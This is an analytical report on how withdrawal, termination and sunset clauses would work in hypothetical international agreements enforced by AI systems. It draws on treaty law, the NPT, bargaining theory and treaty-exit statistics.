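# Withdrawal rights and sunset clauses for AI-enforced international agreements

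## How treaties end and what an AI enforcer changes

A withdrawal clause sets out how one member state may leave while the treaty continues for the others. A sunset clause ends a treaty, or some of the duties in it, on a set date unless the members renew it. For most of their history these clauses have played a modest role, because no higher authority could hold a state in a treaty against its will. A government can leave, though it may lose goodwill and trade and, if other states care enough, face sanctions or a complaint to the United Nations Security Council.

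In this report, an AI enforcer is an AI system that the members of an agreement empower to detect breaches and act on them. An AI-enforced agreement is an international agreement that relies at least partly on such a system for enforcement. No such agreement exists. The idea appears mainly in proposals to limit the development of advanced AI, whose proponents doubt that governments would trust each other's promises. If such a system worked, it could hold a state to a treaty it wanted to leave, so drafters would have to settle questions that they can now leave vague.

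That vagueness has been useful. People interpret the exit clause of an ordinary treaty, and foreign ministries can argue for years over whether a government has met its terms because nothing forces an answer. Diplomats can accept conflicting answers about whether North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognize the departure as legitimate, while a fact sheet, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), counts 188 member states, excluding North Korea.

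For an AI enforcer, a treaty's withdrawal clause is an operating instruction. Suppose a state gives notice that it is leaving an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and the next morning it starts a training run above the cap. The enforcer will either treat the run as a breach and act against it, or treat it as lawful conduct by a non-member and leave it alone. It can refer the question to a conference only if someone built in that option, and the run would continue while it waited for an answer.

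### Five things that people call the end of a treaty

Withdrawal is one state's lawful departure from an agreement that continues for the others. Treaties also use the older word "denunciation", which means nearly the same thing. Termination ends the agreement for all its parties, the states it currently binds. In a treaty between two states, withdrawal by either one also terminates the agreement.

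Suspension temporarily pauses some or all of a treaty's duties but leaves the treaty in existence. Expiry ends a treaty on a date set in its text unless the parties renew it. New START, which capped the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, went through both. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, a step Washington called legally invalid, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (War on the Rocks, 2026).

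Some duties also outlast the treaty that created them. Many investment treaties protect existing foreign investments for ten years or more after a state leaves. Investment lawyers often call such a provision a sunset clause, but that term usually means nearly the opposite, so "survival clause" is clearer.

A human secretariat can improvise when a treaty's status changes, but an AI enforcer must be designed to behave differently in each case. After a withdrawal, it must stop acting against one state and continue acting for the rest. After a termination, it has nothing left to enforce, and somebody must have the authority and the technical means to shut it down. During a suspension, its sensors and powers remain in place but inactive, which may worry the states that asked for the pause. Expiry is the easiest case to automate because it happens on a fixed date, but the agreement would then lapse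 even if negotiators were two days from a renewal. A survival clause is the strangest case because it would give the enforcer some continuing authority over a state outside the agreement.

Drafters have little experience of writing specific criteria that would void a whole treaty. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that contained them. The texts deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has reached its goal.

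### The default rules in the Vienna Convention

When a treaty's own clauses don't settle a question, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Four of the convention's articles govern most exits.

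Under Article 54, whose wording Finke reproduces, termination or withdrawal may take place "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty" or "at any time by consent of all the parties". Drafters therefore have almost complete freedom to make leaving easy, slow, expensive or impossible. Even where a treaty has no exit clause, the parties can release one of their number or end the whole treaty if they all agree. Irrevocable enforcement, meaning enforcement that no party and no agreed procedure can switch off or leave, would be stricter than the law of treaties, because it would continue even if the parties unanimously agreed to stop it.

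Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal. Parties may not leave such a treaty unless they evidently intended to allow withdrawal or "the nature of the treaty" implies a right to it, and a state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke gives the UN Charter as an example of an agreement without termination conditions. Leaving withdrawal terms out of an AI-enforced agreement is a poor choice because deciding whether either exception applies requires historical evidence and legal argument, and an enforcer that had to decide alone would be acting as a court.

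Article 60 covers material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, one side's material breach entitles the other to terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others may unanimously suspend or terminate it, either toward the violator alone or among all parties. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any party except the violator may suspend its own obligations. Arms control is the standard example of this last situation, and a cap on AI development would probably fall under it too, since cheating by one state could leave every compliant state exposed.

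Article 60 lets the injured states decide whether to invoke a breach as grounds for suspending or ending the treaty. The breach does not release the violator from its own obligations. In practice, an AI enforcer's finding of a breach would be the evidence other states could use to justify no longer complying. A false alarm could therefore wrong the accused state and give every other state a plausible excuse to suspend the treaty.

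Under Article 62, a state may rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change would "radically" transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state may not rely on a change caused by its own breach. Courts have been strict. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the doctrine against a treaty on dams in the Danube.

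Finke thinks that one likely trigger in an AI agreement would be a non-signatory state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have. But the change must be one that nobody foresaw, and any negotiator of an AI limit would raise this prospect early. A state that had discussed it could hardly claim later that it was unforeseen. If drafters want that event to allow withdrawal, they will have to write it into the exit clause.

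### Article X of the NPT

The best-known exit clause of this type is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. The article's first paragraph covers withdrawal, and its second covers how long the treaty lasts.

Under paragraph 1, each party, exercising its national sovereignty, has the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events in question. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether these events justify leaving, and the text gives nobody else the power to approve or refuse its reasons. Outsiders can check only whether the state followed the procedure, which means checking that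 the notice reached everyone who should have received it, that it contained a statement, and that three months have passed.

Software could check most of that list. Problems would arise if the designers also had an enforcer judge whether the events were really extraordinary. The NPT lets a state exercise the right to withdraw for itself, but under this design the state would have to apply to the enforcer, which might refuse.

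Paragraph 2 required a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide by a majority of the parties whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. A majority could thus bind a reluctant minority to a longer treaty, although each state in that minority still had the withdrawal right in paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 has no rule for a conference that fails to decide. People can work around such a gap, but an AI enforcer whose mandate depended on the vote would need to be set before the conference to either continue or stop if there was no decision.

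### How strong the enforcer is

The weight of an exit clause depends on what the enforcer could do to a state that ignored it. Consider three cases.

An AI enforcer might only monitor and report. It would compare satellite images, electricity records and chip sales from all parties, and alert them when a data center seems to exceed the agreed limit. A state that withdraws can stop sending records, remove the sensors from its territory and turn inspectors away. The system can still use whatever it observes from outside, so the remaining parties learn quickly that something has changed, but nothing stops the state from doing what it left to do. This is close to the situation Finke assumes throughout, in which signatories cannot halt each other's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Better monitoring makes it harder to breach the agreement secretly, but about as easy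 as before to leave it openly.

A stronger arrangement would build the restraint into the AI systems that governments themselves use. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except where those would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse a ministry's order to help with a forbidden training run. A state that wanted out would still own the computers, though, and could replace the agents with others that had no such restraint, try to retrain them, or give the work to human staff. How hard this would be depends on how far the state had come to rely on the agents. The article envisions agents doing economic, logistical, military and intelligence work, and a government that had handed over most of the work in all four areas could not replace them quickly. The treaty would restrain it until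 the replacements were ready, and perhaps not much longer.

Now suppose the enforcer controls something the state needs or fears. Finke mentions proposals in which signatories collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. If an AI system held those keys, and every advanced chip in the member states needed a new cryptographic permit each month, a state that withdrew without the enforcer's recognition would lose its AI industry when the permits lapsed. It would keep its engineers, its published research, any chips that never needed a permit, and the models it had already trained, though it might not have the hardware to run them. It could try to break the locks or build its own chip supply.

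How long that would take is disputed, mostly by interested parties. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips available to them while they built their own supply, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, chip keys would constrain China for years. But China is already working to do without foreign chips, even with no treaty in place.

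Weapons are the extreme case. An enforcer with missiles or the means for cyberattacks could attack a former member as easily as a current one, whereas a chip lock affects only the chips that carry it and constrains a state less as the state finds other hardware. Withdrawing from a treaty enforced with weapons would change a state's legal position but not its exposure to attack. The state could hide its facilities, defend them, or threaten retaliation against whoever it held responsible for the enforcer, and all of these are preparations for conflict.

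A state can leave a treaty with or without an exit clause if the AI enforcer only monitors compliance, but once the enforcer controls keys or weapons, the state's freedom to leave depends in practice largely on how the enforcer interprets the clause.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

The two leading AI powers have agreed to nothing close to these arrangements. Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, and the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). War on the Rocks classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent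 to each other, and notes that neither includes enforcement or verification.

Even the incident channel needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, that each government would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Bessent said on 11 November that the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the round promised for November took place as a formal session.

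Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The evidence for this is thin. VOA found no mention of the understanding in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Still, the claim is consistent with a 2024 agreement between the two countries on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.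 KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

By early December the two leaders were days from their fourth meeting that year, but their militaries had still not finished a separate memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

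Governments hardly need an exit clause to leave arrangements this loose, since they can just stop answering. Russia did much the same in 2023, when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

The stated commitment to human control would matter more if talks turned to enforcement. An AI that launched strikes on a treaty violator without a person's approval would plainly go against the understanding that Bessent described. A system that withheld chip permits might not, because switching off a data center is not obviously a military operation, though it would fit poorly with Xi's broader formula. Negotiators could satisfy both by requiring human officials to approve each act of enforcement. But if those officials answered to the governments subject to enforcement, any government that could order its own official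 to refuse could escape the agreement, regardless of the withdrawal clause.

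## Deciding whether members may leave at all

Drafters have to decide whether to allow withdrawal before they settle notice periods. A ban on leaving would have real force only if the enforcer controlled something like chip permits or weapons. The main argument for using that power comes from research on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

### The promise a stronger state will break

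War is expensive, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a country called Strongland that has an 80% chance of defeating its neighbor Weakville. The two could divide what is at stake roughly 80 to 20 instead of fighting.

Scholars often attributed states' failure to settle disputes without war to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought this incomplete because it does not explain why states can't strike a bargain on their own. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because both know that one of them will later have a reason to break it.

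Suppose Strongland and Weakville dispute a territory that yields 100 this decade and 100 the next. War costs each side 20, and the winner keeps the territory for both decades. Strongland's chance of winning is 80% today but will fall to 10% by the next decade. If it attacks now, it can expect 140, which is 80% of 200 minus the 20 that war costs it. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this decade. By the next decade, Weakville will be the likely winner and would rather fight than hand over more than 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to Strongland, so it attacks.

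Both countries would do better if Weakville could bind itself to pay 50 in the second decade. Strongland would get 150 instead of 140, and Weakville would get 50 instead of the 20 it can expect from the war. But Strongland knows that Weakville will have no reason to pay that much once it is strong.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the general case, in which the weaker side has to promise its temporarily stronger rival at least as much as the rival could lock in by force. If power shifts far and fast enough, the weaker side is certain to want to break that promise later. Powell argues that this mechanism connects kinds of conflict that Fearon had described separately, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack.

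A commitment problem can remain even when both sides have goodwill. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at Glance, points out that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one. Patience can make the problem worse. The political scientist Tingley argues that when power is shifting, a declining state that cares more about the future has more reason to fight now, because it gives more weight to the years in which it will be weak. A leader may also leave office before a promise falls due. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model negotiations in which one government may lose the next election, and cite the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as arrangements that successors did not honor.

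Advanced AI could produce an unusually large and fast shift of this kind. The LessWrong essay argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government that expected to lose such a race might attack its rival's data centers even if the rival promised to share the benefits later. In a milder outcome, no government attacks, but none slows its AI development either.

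An AI enforcer that no one could leave would let Weakville make its offer credible. Supporters compare it to contract law, where people can rely on strangers' signatures because the state enforces contracts. They also note that governments have sometimes created an enforcer with power over themselves, as the American states and the members of the European Union did. But these precedents are better evidence for joint enforcement than for permanent membership, because the two unions treated exit differently. The US Constitution has no secession clause, and it took a civil war to establish that states could not leave. The EU's treaties have had an explicit exit clause since 2009, and Britain has used it.

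If Weakville can withdraw at will, it will take ten years of peace, leave as soon as it is strong, and keep the 50. Strongland can foresee this, so it attacks as before. To solve this, Weakville only has to stay until it has paid. The commitment problem is therefore a reason for an agreement to outlast the shift in power. It is a reason for a permanent agreement only if further shifts keep coming or nobody can tell when they have ended, and either seems possible with AI.

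The argument for enforcement depends on AI improving coordination faster than it increases the danger of one side winning outright, and nobody has shown that it would. The progress that might make an AI enforcer possible would also speed up the shifts in power, and a government that could not accept the risk of losing might attack before negotiations got anywhere.

An AI enforcer's behavior is also hard to predict, even for engineers who can inspect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Supporters reply that rivals could train the system together, inspect it together and accept some remaining uncertainty, since the agreement only has to be better than war. This is a reasonable answer to doubts that states would join, but it is less persuasive as an argument for permanence, because a government can accept more uncertainty about a system it can leave.

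### Why a longer deal is harder to strike

Permanence also affects the negotiations before enforcement begins. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two phases. In the first, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favorite and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they agree, the second phase begins, and each can gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

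Cheating does not pay under a deal if

rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c₂)/(a − (1 − z))] }

Here z is state 1's yearly benefit from keeping the deal, and 1 − z is state 2's. A state that cheats gets an amount a per year until the other side detects it and responds, which takes time Δ. The costs of having no cooperation are c₁ for state 1 and c₂ for state 2. The discount rate r measures how much less a state values next year's benefits than this year's, so a state with a low r cares a great deal about the future. The deal holds if the states catch cheating quickly, care about the future, gain little by cheating and lose a lot when cooperation ends. Lopsided deals are harder to sustain because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

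An AI enforcer that detected and answered breaches almost at once would push Δ toward zero, and nearly any deal would then hold, including very lopsided ones. Governments would have more reason to negotiate seriously, since they would not expect the agreement to collapse, but they would also have more to bargain over. In Fearon's model, there are two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. If only one is enforceable, there is nothing to bargain about. If both are, each state has a reason to hold out for its favorite, and the more it values the future, the longer it will hold out.

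Call the better and worse deals for state 1 x and y. If the states don't agree immediately, the expected wait is

(x − y) / ( r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] )

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The expected wait for a deal is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. At a discount rate of 5% the expected wait is two years, and at 1% it is ten. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium the model allows.

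The result also holds for agreements that expire. The less time states have to benefit from cooperation, the sooner they settle on average, because they gain less by holding out. Fearon did not model an exit right, but it should have a similar effect, because a state that accepted the worse terms could later leave or threaten to leave, so negotiators would be arguing over terms for the next several years rather than permanently.

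Fearon's model allows only two deals, whereas diplomats can usually split the difference. If states can make any offer and know each other's position, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement however much the states value the future. When states have private information, predictions vary, and some models predict that states agree faster when delay does them less harm, the opposite of Fearon's result. He therefore claims only that long time horizons will sometimes produce damaging standoffs. In his formula, standoffs are shorter when having no agreement is more harmful. If the harm to each state rises from 5 to 20 in his example, the expected wait falls from a year to three months. Governments that were frightened enough of an AI race might settle permanent terms quickly.

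Exit rights also cause bargaining problems, because a state that can leave can threaten to do so to get better terms. Fearon discusses cases in which one party threatens to abandon an existing arrangement unless the others adjust it, such as American threats to start trade wars. An exit right may shorten the first negotiation but lead to many later ones.

Some governments resisted permanence in the NPT negotiations for much the same reasons the theory suggests. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the first American draft, in 1965, had an indefinite duration and the Soviet draft of 1967 an unlimited one. America's European allies objected. A German official worried that the treaty would prevent German industry from keeping up with modern technology. The Swiss thought an unlimited commitment hardly conceivable in a field developing so fast and unpredictably. Italy's representative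 warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst.

During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with states free to leave at the end of it on six months' notice. The Soviet Union objected that this made leaving too easy. The negotiators settled on twenty-five years, though Germany had wanted five to ten. By 1995, when the parties made the treaty permanent, the United States' allies had dropped their objections. According to Onderco, this was partly because the United States had given them military aid and security guarantees, and partly because nuclear weapons had come to seem undesirable in several European countries. The two superpowers could not get a permanent treaty at the start, even though they agreed on it, but the parties accepted permanence after a long trial and some compensation.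 A permanent AI agreement would require states to accept permanence without a trial period.

### What states can learn from a limited term

A trial period is valuable because it gives governments information. Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits until they have lived under it. The greater this uncertainty, the more they gain from a limited term followed by renegotiation. A limited term is less useful when there is more noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, because governments that can't tell whether the treaty produced a result learn little from waiting. The paper's case study is the NPT.

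*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states might not commit to an agreement at all if they expect circumstances to change its value, and that a limited duration insures them against such changes. Koremenos's tests on a random sample of agreements supported the prediction that uncertainty makes limited terms more common.

The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. According to Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A permanent division would have been too hard to negotiate. Because the agreement was temporary, every member had an interest in keeping to it while it lasted, and the members redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983.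 Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. The cooperation lasted about twenty-five years, longer than any single agreement.

Koremenos also warns against treating permanence as a sign of serious intent, since a government may readily sign a permanent treaty that requires very little. She argues that the coffee agreements constrained the United States more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. An AI agreement could also end up permanent but undemanding if negotiators made its limits vague to win acceptance of permanence, although vague limits would be hard to enforce.

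How much of this applies to AI depends on what governments would be trying to learn. Within a few years they would learn how often the enforcer raised false alarms, how much the limits cost their industries, and whether the chip permits arrived on time. They would learn much less about whether the agreement was preventing a catastrophe. If an unrestricted race had a 2% chance of disaster each year, five years without one would be likely with or without a treaty. This is an extreme case of the noise Koremenos describes. Her argument is a good reason to let states revisit the division of costs and the enforcer's conduct, but a weaker reason to expect a trial period to settle whether limits are needed.

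Another difference between coffee and AI favors making AI agreements permanent. Members who left the coffee quota system could sell more coffee, and the others could respond, but a state that left an AI agreement at the right moment might gain an advantage that nobody could reverse.

### Whether a superpower would sign

An obvious objection to these arguments is that powerful governments would not consider giving up control for good. If China proposed a permanent agreement, American politicians could accuse it of trying to slow the United States down. Even a president who was convinced would need to persuade their political and business supporters to surrender power that the country could never take back. The president would have to do this before the agreement had any international backing, and governments less worried about AI might treat it as a power grab.

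People who have worked on the terms of such an agreement reply that the objection overlooks the circumstances, since negotiations would begin only if at least some leaders seriously feared superintelligence. The members would then try to keep AI infrastructure away from non-parties, much as states now try to stop the spread of nuclear technology. A government that joined would have chips to run existing AI models, while one that refused might get no chips or have its AI projects disrupted by the members. On this account, neither refusing nor withdrawing would be very tempting.

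The reply is convincing for a middle-sized country facing a coalition that already exists, but less so for the founders. Until the United States and China have both signed, there is no coalition to shut either of them out, and their signatures matter most. The reply also weakens the case for permanence. If leaving would be so unattractive, drafters could permit it with little risk, and a superpower would find an agreement that allows withdrawal much easier to defend at home.

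Supporters of permanence expect trust to grow as governments hand more military and economic work to AI, so that leaders would be asking systems they already relied on to enforce a deal. For now, the understanding on human control that Bessent described after the November summit is evidence against this. Growing trust would also reassure only the people in power at the time. A permanent agreement would preserve the balance of power on the day of signing, and whatever aims the strongest leaders had then.

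### Putting numbers on the choice

An invented example shows how a government might weigh a permanent agreement against one with an exit right. Suppose staying out is worth 0 to a state, and a permanent agreement is worth 10 if it goes well. If it goes badly, perhaps because the enforcer malfunctions or a non-party overtakes the members, the state cannot leave and loses 60. An exit right cuts that loss to 10, but it also cuts the gain to 6, because partners who might receive a withdrawal notice at any time trust each other less, so they keep chips in reserve and share less information.

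Let p be the chance that the agreement goes badly. A permanent agreement has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 60p = 10 − 70p, and one that allows exit has an expected value of 6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p.

| Chance of going badly | Permanent agreement | Agreement with exit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 5.2 | Permanent |
| 10% | 3.0 | 4.4 | Exit |
| 20% | −4.0 | 2.8 | Exit |
| 40% | −18.0 | −0.4 | Stay out |

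Permanence is better when p is below about 7%, where the two lines cross. Above about 14%, a permanent agreement has negative value and no state joins, but states would still join an agreement with an exit as long as p is below 37.5%.

These thresholds matter most when governments disagree about p. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5% and another, whose signature is essential, puts it at 20%. The first would prefer a permanent agreement, but the second won't sign one. Both will join an agreement with an exit right, and the first gets only 1.3 less than it would have under a permanent one. An agreement that needs every major AI power therefore has to be acceptable to the government that puts the risk highest.

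The result depends heavily on the loss of 60. If being trapped meant a loss of only 30, permanence would be the better choice up to a p of about 17%, and states would join a permanent agreement up to a p of 25%. The loss would be small if the enforcer only monitored, and could be far above 60 if it had weapons.

The choice also depends on how much an exit right would reduce trust. If the exit right lowered the gain only from 10 to 9, a permanent agreement would be better only below about 2%. If it lowered the gain to 2, a permanent agreement would be better up to about 14%, and hardly anyone who refused one would accept an agreement with an exit. There is no direct evidence on how much an exit right would reduce trust between members of an AI agreement. Because of the commitment problem, the loss would probably be greatest between rivals whose relative power was changing fast.

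The example also sets the value of staying out at 0, while the reply to the superpower objection implies that it would be much lower. If non-parties could expect −20, states would join a permanent agreement up to a p of about 43%. An exit right would still become better at 7%, because a worse outcome outside makes both agreements more attractive by the same amount. That threshold would move only if states that left ended up as badly off as non-parties. If leaving a failed agreement cost 20 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

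The example assumes that p is the same with and without an exit right. Members who can leave may be able to insist on early repairs to the enforcer, which would lower p, or a string of departures may wreck the agreement, which would raise it. The example also uses average outcomes, but a government that regarded the loss of 60 as the end of the country might refuse to run the risk whatever the benefits. Governments would also have to guess p, because no system of this kind has ever existed.

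### Between permanence and free exit

Drafters can combine permanence and free exit, for example by allowing withdrawal only after a minimum term. The Paris Agreement has a short minimum term, barring withdrawal for three years after it entered into force and requiring a year's notice after that. In the example, suppose a minimum term gave a gain of 8 and a loss of 25, because a state might have to wait for the term to end. Its expected value would be 8 − 33p, which is higher than that of either permanence or free exit when p is between about 5% and 12%. A minimum term also suits the commitment problem if the dangerous shift in power has a likely end date. If negotiators guess too early a date, states could be free to leave just as the shift reaches its worst point.

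An agreement could also let members leave at any time but impose a penalty, such as losing a deposit or access to shared computing. The penalty should be large enough that a state would not leave for a passing advantage, and small enough that it would still leave an agreement that had gone badly wrong. In the example, leaving is still better than being trapped if the total loss from leaving is below 60. But a state that has become much stronger may be able to easily absorb the penalty. The others would need to hold the deposit beforehand, and its value would have to keep up with the potentially enormous gains from breakout, the rush to build a forbidden capability before others can respond.

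Exit by consent requires the approval of other members. The Vienna Convention already allows withdrawal by unanimous consent, but an AI-enforced agreement would also need a mechanism for it, such as a procedure for all parties to instruct the enforcer to release one of them. This would help if the enforcer malfunctioned and harmed everyone, because they would all want the same thing. It would do little for a state harmed by an agreement that benefited the others. A rival with a veto could refuse, or demand something in return. Drafters could lower the requirement to a large majority, but a state's release would then depend on how many allies it had.

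Negotiators could also make a few duties permanent and let states leave the rest. In Fearon's formula, the expected wait for a deal grows with the distance between the two sides' preferred deals, so permanence should be easiest to negotiate for duties on which the parties barely disagree. A ban on AI systems launching nuclear weapons might qualify, since the United States and China already endorsed human control over such decisions in 2024. A cap on training runs would not, because its level determines who stays ahead. But duties that decide who stays ahead are the ones a rising state will want to escape, so making only the uncontroversial duties permanent would leave most of the commitment problem unsolved.

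Finke comes closest to recommending that drafters leave a withdrawal right out of an AI agreement. His proposed limit on training includes one largely because he assumes that some non-party has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. If there were no such state, he would drop the clause. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and to the disputes caused by withdrawals from the NPT and from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

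If no non-party can catch up, members do lose one of the best reasons to leave. But the naval treaty is weak evidence for having no exit and a better precedent for a minimum term. After a minimum of about fourteen years, any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan did give notice. Finke's own agreement would also expire after five years unless the parties extended it, so removing the withdrawal clause would commit a member only for a few years. Nothing in his setting physically stops a trapped state from breaking the agreement, and he expects this to become more likely when an agreement leaves too little room for sovereignty. Under a powerful enforcer, such a state would have to disable the enforcer first.

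Finke's condition, that no non-party could catch up, is also a forecast. It might no longer hold ten years after the members sign, and according to his paper, governments will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal would also bring back the uncertainty of Article 56. Drafters who accept Finke's reasoning could avoid that uncertainty by explicitly banning withdrawal until a non-party acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit.

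## What treaty records show about exit rights and membership

Bargaining models suggest that a government might refuse an agreement it could never leave, and Finke expects governments to prefer an AI agreement they can leave. Treaty records allow a rough test. If exit rights attract members, treaties that are easier to leave should have more members, other things being equal. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in environmental treaties, trade rules and international organizations, and their results conflict.

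### How common exit clauses are

Governments rarely sign a treaty with no lawful way out. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements. About 70% had a withdrawal clause, and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a member set aside a particular duty for a while without leaving. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or limit on duration.

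International organizations omit exit clauses more often than ordinary treaties do. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, found exit clauses in the founding documents of 146 out of 264 organizations created since 1944, or 55%. The World Health Organization and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, have none. An AI-enforced agreement with a permanent staff and a governing council would be more like these organizations than like an ordinary treaty, so its drafters would have precedents for omitting an exit clause.

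Drafters seem to slow withdrawal when members are strongly tempted to cheat. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found longer notice periods where each member could gain by letting the others do the work. This problem would be acute under a cap on AI training.

States also prefer withdrawal clauses they already know. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, found that a state that had signed four treaties with a given notice period had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed only one. They attribute this to government lawyers who work on one treaty after another and grow comfortable with familiar wording. An unfamiliar clause on irrevocable enforcement would lack this advantage, though Peacock et al. expect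 habit to matter less when the stakes are high. By contrast, Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, took the variety of exit rules as a sign that governments tailor them to each treaty. He reviewed the model clauses that international bodies publish for treaty drafters and found six main types, ranging from allowing members to leave at any time to not mentioning withdrawal at all.

### How often states leave

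States leave treaties more often than international lawyers used to assume. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those concluded from 1945 to 1949.

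Many of the exits in these figures are administrative. A state that ratifies the newer version of certain labor conventions automatically leaves the older one, and foreign ministries sometimes withdraw from treaties that no longer have any effect. But the databases don't record threats to leave, which can change a treaty even if no state leaves. Helfer also excluded treaties with no exit clause, so his count can't show whether members leave those less often.

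A later count by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. Daßler and colleagues cite their work for the finding that exit clauses don't generally seem to make exit more likely. Daßler and colleagues explain this by arguing that powerful members treat other members better when those members can leave, so an exit right may improve how members are treated even if no one uses it.

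These numbers are somewhat reassuring for drafters who fear that an exit right would lead most members to leave an AI agreement. But few of the treaties counted gave a state nearly as much to gain by leaving as it might gain from breakout.

A clause meant to keep states in a treaty can have a different effect. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, studied 473 investment treaties across 112 countries and 50 years. Their survival clauses were supposed to constrain countries that import capital, but Wu argues that a long survival period may instead benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. Presumably such a government loses little by ending the treaty, because its existing investors stay protected and new ones no longer need the treaty to trust the government.

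### Whether an exit right brings in members

The usual argument is that an exit clause, like a limited term, works as insurance. Helfer expects it to bring in more states and let them accept more demanding obligations, but also to make members invest less in a treaty their partners may leave. He did not measure any of these effects.

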